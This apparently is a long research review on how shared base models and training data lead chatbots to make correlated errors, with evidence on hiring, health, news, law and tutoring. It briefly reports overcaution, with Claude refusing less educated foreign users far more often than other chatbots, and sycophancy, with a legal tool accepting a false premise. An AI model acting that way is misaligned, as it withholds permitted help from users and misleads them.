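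The ratio H is hard to interpret without the failure rates. If two systems each fail half of all people, H can be at most 2, and that value means they fail exactly the same people. If they each fail 10 per cent, H can reach 10, and a value of 2 means only that 2 per cent of people are failed by both, instead of the 1 per cent expected if the failures were independent.

When many systems make identical decisions, a person is far more likely to be rejected by all of them than if the systems decided independently. If 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants and judge them independently, an applicant's chance of getting no interview is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. If all 20 use the same ranking, it is 75 per cent.

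### Sharing data and sharing a base model

To test whether shared parts lead to shared failures, Bommasani and colleagues first varied the training data. They trained simple classifiers to make different predictions about the same people. With American census data, for example, the classifiers predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The researchers trained all the classifiers on the same sample of people in one condition, and each on a separate sample of the same size from the same population in the other.

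Classifiers trained on the same sample generally failed the same people more often. This held, with some exceptions, across three datasets and four kinds of classifier, and the difference was clearest when the samples were small. Error rates were nearly the same whether or not the classifiers shared a sample, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the effect. In the census data, joint failures were concentrated on particular individuals much more than on racial groups, for which H stayed close to 1.

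The results for sharing a foundation model were less consistent. Bommasani and colleagues adapted CLIP, a model that links pictures with words, to spot earrings and, separately, necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The two classifiers failed on the same photographs less often than two classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that the classifiers trained from scratch picked up the same quirks from the celebrity photographs, the only ones they had seen, while CLIP's much broader training protected against this. If that explanation is right, a shared base model can make errors more independent when the alternative is for every builder to train on the same small dataset.

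How builders adapted the model also mattered. Training only a new last layer on top of CLIP led to more homogenization than fine-tuning the whole model. The same was true of RoBERTa, a small language model, when it was adapted to four tasks, including classifying film reviews and detecting hate speech. But how much of the base model stayed the same did not reliably predict homogenization. A method that left 99.92 per cent of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged produced about as much homogenization as one that could change them all. The language experiments included no models trained from scratch, so they compare ways of adapting a base model but don't show whether sharing one causes harm.

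These classifiers are very unlike chatbots, and each did a different task. Two chatbots answering the same question have more opportunity to make the same mistake.

### Different models, the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines shared mistakes among more than 350 language models. The researchers used the models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the other, HELM, run by Stanford. Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so the researchers counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer.

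| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Added by having the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by having the same architecture | 7.6 points | not measured |
| Added if both models were well above average in accuracy | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

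The last three rows come from a statistical model that estimates each factor's contribution while holding the others fixed. "Well above average" means one standard deviation above the mean. On HELM, two accurate models from different companies would therefore agree on more of their mistakes than two average models from the same company.

A shared architecture is only a rough sign of a shared base model, because developers can train separate models to the same design. Some individual pairs of models provide clearer evidence. When both models were wrong, two of Meta's Llama models, one of which extended the other's family to images, chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. A Google model called text-unicorn and a model from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, did so 99.87 per cent of the time, and these shared errors covered about 22 per cent of all the questions. Kim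 and colleagues knew of no public connection between the Google and Writer models. Agreement that close is hard to explain by chance, and a customer who switched from one to the other would have gained almost nothing.

The comparison with random guessing exaggerates how much the models have in common, because models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to being right. Errors in the answer key would also exaggerate the similarity, because two good models would both give the true answer and both be marked wrong. Such errors might also explain part of the link with accuracy, since the few questions that a very good model gets wrong are more likely to be ambiguous or badly marked. But they would not explain why models from the same developer agree more often than others.

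In a second experiment, the researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 real résumés fitted 30 real job descriptions. They simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers' decisions had been independent. H is therefore about 63. Applying to all 20 employers gave an applicant about the same chance of an interview as applying to five or six independent ones.

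Some of that exclusion was justified, because some applicants were bad candidates for the job. To separate mistakes from sound judgements, Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the pairings themselves and measured how far each model's rating was from theirs. For two models of average quality from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Ratings of a résumé are subjective, so some of this correlation could arise because the models shared a reasonable view that differed from the researchers'. Still, the models clearly had much more in common than you would expect of models from different companies.

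Limiting employers to models from one company, or to each company's latest model, excluded slightly more applicants than choosing at random from all 20 models. Giving every employer the same model had a much larger effect. Using different models therefore helps, but changing supplier does not ensure an independent decision. A shared base model cannot be the only cause, because models from companies that train their own also share errors. Training on overlapping web text is a plausible reason, though Kim and colleagues did not test it.

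The same problem affects anyone who asks a second chatbot to check the first. Suppose each of two chatbots answers 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they pick wrong options at random, they agree on the right answer 64 per cent of the time and on a wrong one 1.3 per cent of the time, so about 2 per cent of the answers they agree on are wrong. Now suppose both are wrong on 12 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60 per cent of those cases, as on HELM. Then about 9 per cent of the answers they agree on are wrong. Their agreement is still good evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

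Shared errors also cause problems for developers who use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. The effect was larger when the judge and the model it graded came from the same company.

How much a user gains by switching chatbots probably depends on where the fault began. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users far more often than GPT-4 and Llama did, so moving to another company's chatbot would have solved the problem. Fijian speakers have fewer options because little Fijian text exists for any developer to train on.

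### What retraining can and cannot fix

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate models that seldom all fail the same person, and they find that the answer depends on why the models fail.

One cause is missing data. Suppose a lender's training data ought to include a small group of reliable borrowers who make up a share p of the population. The chance that a sample of n people contains none of them is

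(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the group is one person in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 people misses it about 37 per cent of the time. Every model trained on a sample that misses the group may then reject these borrowers, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from people who should not get a loan. Training 20 models on that sample instead of one doesn't help. The only general remedy is more data, and it takes a sample of about 4,600 people to bring the chance of missing the group below 1 per cent.

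The other cause is chance within the training process, such as the random values a model starts from. Here, training again on the same data can help. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for most samples, the probability that all k models fail a given person is at most

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

In this formula, q is the chance that a single training run gets the person wrong, and ρ measures how much the result depends on the sample. Specifically, ρ is the largest chance that two runs with the same random settings but different samples disagree about a person. If q is 5 per cent and ρ is 1 per cent, the bound for five models is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent, and it holds for at least 90 per cent of samples. But making ρ that small takes a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues say that a developer who only wants to avoid shared failures would usually do better to train each model on a separate part of the data.

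An appendix extends the argument to products that share a base model. Let q_B be the chance that a product built on base model B fails a certain person. If k products share one base and their makers fine-tune them independently, then

average of (q_B)ᵏ ≥ (average of q_B)ᵏ,

where the averages are over the base models that pretraining might have produced. The left side is the chance that all k products fail the person when they share a base, and the right side is the chance when each has its own. Imagine that one possible base model in ten leads every product to fail this person, while the other nine never do. Five products with separate, independently trained bases would all fail the person once in 100,000 cases. Five products on one base would all do so once in ten.

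Cohen and colleagues conclude that repeating only the fine-tuning cannot generally repair a blind spot that comes from the shared base. Their conclusion does not cover adding new examples aimed at the fault, which worked for some of the biases in earlier experiments. The proofs also concern yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, rather than written answers. Still, they show why having many products can offer less protection than it appears to. If every developer draws on the same public web pages, what is missing from those pages may be missing from all their models, even if no two companies share a base.

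### How concentrated the base models are

A few families of open models are the base for most derivative models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that at least 40 per cent of the derivatives uploaded to Hugging Face between May 2025 and March 2026 were based on Alibaba's Qwen models, and about 10 per cent each on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The report also gives a higher share for Qwen, 69 per cent in February 2026, when Llama's was 11 per cent, down from 25 per cent in November 2023.

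*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7 per cent of model downloads from Hugging Face are of models that have been adapted at least twice. Someone who downloads one may know who adapted it last but not which earlier models it was built on.

These numbers measure concentration only roughly. Qwen is a family of base models of many sizes and generations, so two products built on it may have different weights and different faults. Counting uploads also treats an unused experiment the same as a product with a million users, and it leaves out products that use closed models, such as OpenAI's, through an API.

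Outsiders can seldom tell which products share components, because companies often keep the makeup of their systems private. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that if several products fail the same people unusually often, that could justify requiring their makers to disclose which components the products share. They also note that in 2021 about 700 companies, including more than 30 of the 100 largest in the United States, used hiring software from a single firm, HireVue.

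### When monoculture may do less harm

The example of the 20 employers counts interviews, but applicants care more about jobs, and the number of jobs is limited. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, point out that if 1,000 people apply for 500 openings, 500 will go without a job whether employers use one algorithm or many, although using the same algorithm changes which applicants are left out.

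Monoculture also changes which jobs applicants get. In Peng and Garg's model, each employer sees an imperfect estimate of each applicant's ability and makes an offer to anyone whose estimate is above a cut-off. Under monoculture, all employers see the same estimate, so an applicant who gets one offer gets them all and can take the job they like best. When employers judge independently, many applicants get only one or two offers and have to settle for a job they like less. On average, therefore, applicants do better under monoculture.

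A shared algorithm harms the strong applicants it underrates. If many employers judged independently, at least one would almost certainly recognise these applicants' ability, but under monoculture a single error can shut them out everywhere. However, independent judgement favours people who can send more applications. When Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés, applying for 30 jobs instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find work if employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model. Applicants also got jobs they liked better when employers shared a model, as Peng and Garg had predicted.

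Employers may lose from monoculture even if the shared algorithm is better than their own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed this in a model of two firms that each hire one person. If both use the same ranking, the second firm to choose has to take the second name. If it makes its own ranking, it can take the first name, unless the other firm has already hired that person. Under fairly general conditions, the first name on a separate ranking is a better choice, on average, than the second name on the shared one. They proved that an algorithm can be accurate enough for each firm to prefer it, whatever the other does, and yet leave both with worse hires than if neither had used it.

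Later work suggests that this loss is limited. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that, when firms are free to choose between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it studies. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that results can improve greatly when firms don't all interview the same top scorers. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, employers hired the best people when each used one of the companies' latest models. Those models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

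Hedden and Raghavan go further and reject the claim that monoculture shuts more people out of work. Even when employers judge independently, an applicant whom they all rank second can miss out, because each may prefer somebody different. They also argue that discrimination is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. Their simulations suggest that the best arrangement is a single system that averages many independent assessments. But Hedden and Raghavan consider such independence unrealistic, and Kim and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that language models would provide it.

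These arguments are persuasive for hiring but much weaker for most uses of a chatbot, because they depend on scarcity. When an algorithm wrongly rejects one applicant, another gets the job. Good answers are not scarce in this way, so if several chatbots give a parent the American vaccine schedule instead of the local one, nobody else gets a better answer as a result. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture would probably exclude more people where nothing limits the supply, as with film awards, which could all go to the same actor. Peng and Garg also say that their results do not address the worry that monoculture could spread a racial or social bias.

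## What people ask chatbots and how good the answers are by subject

The harm from a shared error depends on how many people ask about the subject and what they do with the answer. People use ChatGPT mostly outside work, and many ask it about their health, their studies or the news.

### Who uses ChatGPT, and for what

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), and 1.2 billion by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. That December, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed a Bloomberg report that more than 100 million users pay. Only about one user in twelve pays, so results for the most capable models may not describe the answers most people get. The totals count some people twice, because one person may have two accounts or use two devices without logging in.

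Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke University and Harvard University studied about 1.1 million messages from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted the messages so no researcher had to read them. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent of the total in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later. The table shows the main topics in mid-2025.

| Topic | Share of messages | Examples |
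|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | Tutoring, how-to advice, health and self-care |
| Seeking information | 24% | Current events, people, products, recipes |
| Writing | 24% | Editing, emails, translation |
| Multimedia | 7% | Creating or analysing images |
| Technical help | 5% | Programming, calculations |

Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2 per cent of messages over the whole period, programming 4.2 per cent, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9 per cent. At the June 2025 rate of 2.6 billion messages a day, tutoring and teaching would make up more than 260 million of them.

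A base model's faults matter more for some of these requests than for others. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to change text they supply, so a gap in its knowledge does little harm, although a skew in its style might matter. The quality of an answer about current events depends much more on the model's knowledge or the information it can find.

The sample excludes users who gave their age as under 18, opted out of having their messages used for training, or were not logged in. It also excludes deleted conversations and the business and education versions of ChatGPT. The true share of schoolwork is therefore probably higher. Sensitive subjects may also be undercounted if people tend to delete their most private conversations.

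### Different needs in different countries

Broad categories can hide what people in a particular country want from a chatbot. "Practical guidance", for example, covers questions about both symptoms and how to pray. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a separate paper also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, looked for differences between countries. They studied 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who shared their ChatGPT histories. They used OpenAI's categories and also had a program group similar conversations without a fixed list of topics.

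| Country | Personal use | Some prominent subjects, with share of all conversations where given |
|---|---|---|
| India | 61.5% | Health and wellness (8.0%), earning money online (5.7%) |
| Nigeria | 55.0% | Current affairs (7.0%), religious questions |
| Brazil | 63.7% | Health and wellness (9.2%), self-reflection and emotions (5.5%) |
| Pakistan | 55.4% | Urdu–English translation (7.2%), earning money online (5.9%), religious questions |

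Work made up about 21 per cent of conversations across the four countries and coursework about 20 per cent.

These percentages describe only the participants and may not match their countries' populations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited them through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks, which probably explains some of the interest in earning money online. Two-thirds were men, and most were comfortable with technology and English. Office workers would probably have used ChatGPT more for work. Heavy users also have a large influence on the results, since participants had a mean of 162 conversations but a median of 60. People who reach AI through WhatsApp or a search engine don't appear in the data.

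The finding that people use the chatbot mainly for personal purposes is more reliable than the exact percentages. One of the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand, and the program gave the same purpose for 88 per cent of them. Its most common mistake was to label personal conversations as work, which would make personal use look less common than it was.

Participants also told ChatGPT more about themselves over time. Among 449 people with long histories, the share of conversations that the program classed as expressing feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. The program overcounts such conversations, so the share itself is less certain than the fact that it rose. People may have learned that giving more context brings better answers. Newer models may also encourage users to say more, which would probably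 be an effect of fine-tuning. The data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

One of the researchers read 400 of these expressive conversations and found that nearly all also contained a request. One person in India described a long-distance relationship and asked whether the age gap would be acceptable there. A good answer requires local knowledge that chatbots often lack. In India, 69 per cent of expressive conversations were in English, compared with 89 per cent of those that asked ChatGPT to carry out a task. Most of that difference came from the subjects people raised, but it still means that chatbots get some of their most personal questions in the languages they handle less well.

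Neither study checked whether the answers were right. Chatterji and colleagues found that users were more satisfied when they asked for information or advice than when they asked the chatbot to do a task. But satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, because people may also like sycophantic answers.

Accuracy tests usually examine finished products, and few isolate the base model. They can still help identify the cause of a failure. The model may lack the knowledge, its search may return poor sources, fine-tuning may have made its manner unhelpful, or the user and the chatbot may misinterpret each other's messages.

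### Health

Chatbots can have extensive medical knowledge without helping the people who consult them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

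Participants in three of the groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searches the web before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenario. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were about 1.8 times as high as those of people using the models. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, and were right 43 per cent of the time overall.

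The table shows how the models did alone, and how often they named a relevant condition while talking to a participant.

| Model | Relevant condition, given full scenario | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right course of action, given full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants left out much of the useful information before the models gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the case. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked.

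On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, but participants included one in their final answers only about half as often. The advice was hard to use because a chatbot typically suggested about two conditions, and only 34 per cent of all suggestions were correct. Participants did barely better than if they had chosen at random from those suggestions, as 39 per cent of the conditions they finally listed were correct.

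The main failure was therefore in the exchange with the user, but the models also made mistakes of their own. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models chose the wrong course of action 44 per cent of the time even when given the full scenario, so users' misunderstandings cannot explain those errors. People who used Command R+, which had web search, did no better than the others.

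Fine-tuning could probably improve the exchange. Doctors learn to ask about symptoms that a patient doesn't think to mention, and developers could train a chatbot to do the same. They would need to test it on people, because exam questions and simulated patients predicted people's results poorly. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it got the scenario right. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models acting as patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, but their results on a given scenario did not predict how real people had done on it.

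The participants weren't ill, and someone in pain might describe their symptoms more fully or less clearly. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones have more medical knowledge and may generate better questions, but a higher exam score is not evidence that their users will do better.

A more recent test let the AI control the conversation. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that questions a simulated patient and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent. According to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, there were 304 hard cases, and doctors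 without reference materials got 22 per cent of them right.

The comparison with doctors is less fair than it looks. Сизов's Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026) points out that specialists or teams would normally handle such cases, and that Microsoft tested neither. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

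The two results are compatible. The models in the Oxford trial also did very well at naming conditions when they were given the facts directly. In Microsoft's test, the system asks the questions, a simulated patient answers them, and no layperson has to choose among the system's suggestions. The test therefore avoids both points at which the Oxford participants lost information. A useful next trial would have members of the public describe their symptoms to a system that conducts the interview.

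Microsoft's study also shows that a product can depend heavily on its underlying model. MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors, and it can run on models from different companies. Сизов reports that it did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement in diagnosis came from using stronger models. Microsoft's coordination added a further gain. The product inherited a strength from these models, but they were finished models, so pretraining and fine-tuning could both have contributed.

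### News

For news, the weakest part of an answer is often its sources. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports a test by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages, and assessed about 3,000 answers. Of these, 45 per cent had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as a claim with no source or a cited page that did not support the claim, appeared in 31 per cent of answers, and serious accuracy problems in 20 per cent.

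Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, far more than the other assistants, mainly because of its sourcing. The assistants can all search the same web, so such a large difference suggests that much of the problem comes from how each one searches and cites, which a developer can change without a new base model.

Some errors seem to come more from a base model's outdated knowledge. Weeks after Pope Francis died in April 2025, some assistants still named him as the current pope. Either they did not search, or they gave too much weight to what they had learned in training. The assistants also hardly ever declined to answer. This concerns their manner of answering rather than their knowledge, and it fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that developers' tests reward a model for guessing.

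The broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies use their journalism, and they asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own outlets as sources where possible. Assistants can choose sources more freely when answering ordinary questions, so their rate of sourcing problems might be different. The products have also changed since mid-2025. The share of the BBC's test answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51 per cent in its first test, in late 2024, to 37 per cent in this one. No broadcaster from Nigeria, India, Brazil or Pakistan took part, so the results may not hold for the Nigerians who often asked ChatGPT about current affairs.

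### Law

Legal answers need to rest on real authority, but chatbots have become known for inventing court cases. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and research tools that search a legal database before answering on more than 200 questions about American law. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. GPT-4, working without search, hallucinated on 43 per cent of the questions, compared with about 33 per cent for Westlaw's tool and 17 per cent for Lexis+ AI.

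GPT-4's errors are what you would expect of a model recalling rare facts from memory. Tools that search a database have the text of the cases, and their lower error rates suggest that this helps. But they can also fail in new ways, by retrieving a case from the wrong jurisdiction, retrieving one that a later court has overruled, or misreading a relevant one. Because the citation is real, the error can be harder to notice than an invented case.

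The researchers also included questions based on a false premise, such as why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's decision to legalise same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority. One tool answered as if the premise were true and added other false information. This resembles sycophancy, and a better database would not necessarily prevent it.

These systems date from 2024, and later ones did much better. In October 2025, the *Vals Legal AI Report* compared ChatGPT using web search with three specialised legal products and a group of lawyers on legal research. The four AI products scored 74 to 78 per cent overall, and the lawyers 69 per cent. ChatGPT came close to the specialised products, so a general-purpose model with search may now be adequate for many questions about American law. The scores combine accuracy with the quality of sources and presentation,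 so they can't be compared directly with the earlier hallucination rates. Both tests covered the United States, where a great deal of legal text is online. A chatbot answering a tenant in Lagos about eviction would have much less text to draw on.

### Education

A correct explanation may not teach a student much, so the best evidence on tutoring comes from students' results. Two randomised trials from 2026 found opposite effects. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* found that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* found that access to an AI tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. That trial compared sections of the same course, across 30 instructors.

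If scores follow a bell curve, the gain in Sierra Leone would put a student from the middle of the class ahead of about 60 per cent of it, while the loss at the university would leave a similar student ahead of only about 36 per cent. Both effects are large for education. Google DeepMind describes its result as more than a year of typical progress, though it was testing its own company's product.

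The trials differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. One measured mathematics scores over eight weeks and the other measured final grades, and the students were at different stages of their education. The teacher's role could plausibly explain at least part of the contrast. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions and could keep students working through the problems. University students with access to a tutor may have let it do work they would otherwise have learned from. If so, the tutor could have harmed their grades even when all its answers were right.

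The fault would then lie in how the tutor and student interact, and perhaps in the tutor's manner. A student with a deadline may prefer a finished solution to a hint, and preference training could teach the tutor to give the solution. Developers can fine-tune a tutor to hold it back, but a student who dislikes that can open an ordinary chatbot. To test this explanation, researchers could give one group of students a tutor that offers only hints and another group the same model without that restriction, then compare their scores on an exam taken without AI.

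Even a well-designed tutor has little effect if students rarely use it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning service. Students made similarly small gains whether or not their version included an AI tutor, and those who had the tutor seldom used it.

The strongest students in Sierra Leone gained the most, so a tutor can raise the average and still widen the gap between students. Many people who ask ChatGPT to teach them something have no teacher guiding the session, so it is doubtful that the positive result from Sierra Leone applies to them.

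## Arguments over whether one chatbot can suit every subject

The AI tutor that raised scores in Sierra Leone had the defined job of helping pupils with mathematics in lessons led by a teacher. People can ask ChatGPT to do that job and almost any other. A product is fit for purpose if it meets a stated standard for a stated use by stated users. That definition is hard to apply to a chatbot that accepts any question from anyone.

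### What fitness for purpose requires

Imagine an app that identifies wild mushrooms for people who want to eat them. Its maker can photograph the species in one region, have ordinary walkers try the app, and count how often it calls a poisonous mushroom edible. The app is fit for that purpose if

e(u, g) ≤ t(u),

where e(u, g) is the error rate when users of type g put the app to use u, and t(u) is the highest error rate that the use can tolerate. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff on how much the limit can vary. An accuracy of 80 per cent might be enough for classifying irises, but a mushroom you intend to eat may call for 99 per cent or more.

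An overall score can hide a chatbot's poor performance on some subjects. If a chatbot gets 2 per cent of answers wrong on the subjects that make up 95 per cent of questions, and 30 per cent wrong on the rest, its overall error rate is 3.4 per cent. It would meet a limit of 5 per cent despite its high error rate on the less common subjects.

Testing every use separately would be a huge task. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that a chatbot's error rate is below 1 per cent needs about 300 answers without a mistake, because a chatbot with a 1 per cent error rate has about a 5 per cent chance of answering 299 questions in a row correctly (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). For 1,000 subjects and ten kinds of user, that comes to 3 million answers, and a new model would need new tests. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) recruited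 149 doctors to judge answers to 620 real questions. That is about 21 questions for each of 30 medical specialties, too few to say much about any one of them.

Developers can reduce the work of testing a general chatbot by sampling the questions people ask and testing most heavily where a mistake would do the most harm. But someone still has to decide which uses matter and what error rate is acceptable for each, while the maker of an app that only identifies mushrooms has to decide this for just one use.

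### Critics of undefined scope

Raji and colleagues compare general AI benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but whose rooms are arbitrary and whose door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. One benchmark they examine is GLUE, a set of English language tasks that its makers offered as a test of general language understanding. The makers chose the tasks from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of their colleagues, and discarded some for practical reasons such as licensing. Another is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. About 45 per cent of the images in one version came from the United States, and only about 1 per cent each from China and India.

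Adding more tasks to a general benchmark would not help, in their view. They want benchmarks for specific tasks in a known context, along with other methods such as analysing errors and reporting results separately for different groups. Their argument shows that a high score on a general benchmark is poor evidence of general competence, though a model with such a score may still be competent. Developers now test models on far more than GLUE covered. Still, the audits of languages found much the same problem in recent models, which can do well on exams translated into a language but write it badly.

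In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres apply a similar argument to whole systems. Engineers can test a system built for a specific application because they know what it should do and under what conditions. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety. Their example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with very broad abilities. Much of the paper concerns why people want to build AGI. According to the abstract published by DAIR, Gebru's research institute, the ideas behind that goal have roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. The argument about testing does not depend on that historical claim.

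The point about testing applies only partly to ChatGPT, because OpenAI can sample its users' requests and has done so. But the company has not defined which of those requests it commits to answering well.

### The argument against fitness

None of these critics sets out the full case against a general-purpose chatbot in quite this form, but together with the evidence on base models their work suggests the following argument:

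1. A chatbot's competence in a subject depends on what its base model learned.
2. Base models learn some subjects and languages much better than others.
3. Fine-tuning and search do not remove these differences.
4. Users cannot tell which answers fall in the weak areas.
5. A product offered for every question should meet a minimum standard on each.

If all five are true, a chatbot that accepts every question is not fit for some of them.

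Good evidence supports the dependence on the base model, though developers can improve a model's knowledge of a subject later. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models on medical tests. Several of the models were general ones that developers had adapted for medicine. The table gives each model's win rate on tests with checkable answers, which is a weighted average of how often it beat the others.

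| General model | Win rate | Medical version | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 4B | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | MedGemma 27B | 0.502 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.603 | Baichuan M3 | 0.598 |

Medical training helped both Gemma models, but the smaller one with that training still did worse than the larger one without it. Baichuan M3 did slightly worse on these tests than the Qwen model it was built on, but better on open-ended ones, scoring 0.568 to Qwen's 0.516.

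Base models almost certainly learn unevenly, since many tests show large gaps between languages and between countries. A defender of chatbots could reply that every source of advice is uneven, and that nobody calls a family doctor unfit for practice for knowing nothing about tax law. The reply has some force, but patients know what a doctor is for, and a good doctor refers them elsewhere. A better objection is that a chatbot can be weaker in one subject than in another without being bad at it. Claude's exam scores in Yoruba are now almost as high as its scores in English, so a gap can remain after both languages have passed the required standard.

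The claim that fine-tuning and search leave the differences in place is only partly true. Fine-tuning hardly changed the gap in grammar between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages, but legal tools that searched a database made far fewer errors than GPT-4 did from memory. The claim describes some of what developers have done so far, but it is a much weaker guide to what they could do for a subject they chose to work on. Specialised products are the obvious place to check how much they could do.

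### General models against specialised ones

Defenders of general-purpose chatbots point out that broad models often beat specialised ones. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text, found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts, partly because developers had built them on outdated base models and trained them mainly on published research rather than patient records. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but it warned against concluding that medical fine-tuning fails, because the models also differed in age and size.

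Comparing a medical model with the general model it came from is fairer, but the results still depend on the task. Most of the medical models Warner and colleagues tested outperformed their base models, whereas *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical reading of biomedical articles, found that general models did as well as or better than their specialised versions. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma outperformed nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders but was less competitive at planning a patient's care. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, medical training reduced MedGemma's general ability only slightly, and its smallest version was about 500 times cheaper to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. A clinic with a narrow task and a small budget could reasonably prefer MedGemma to a better general model.

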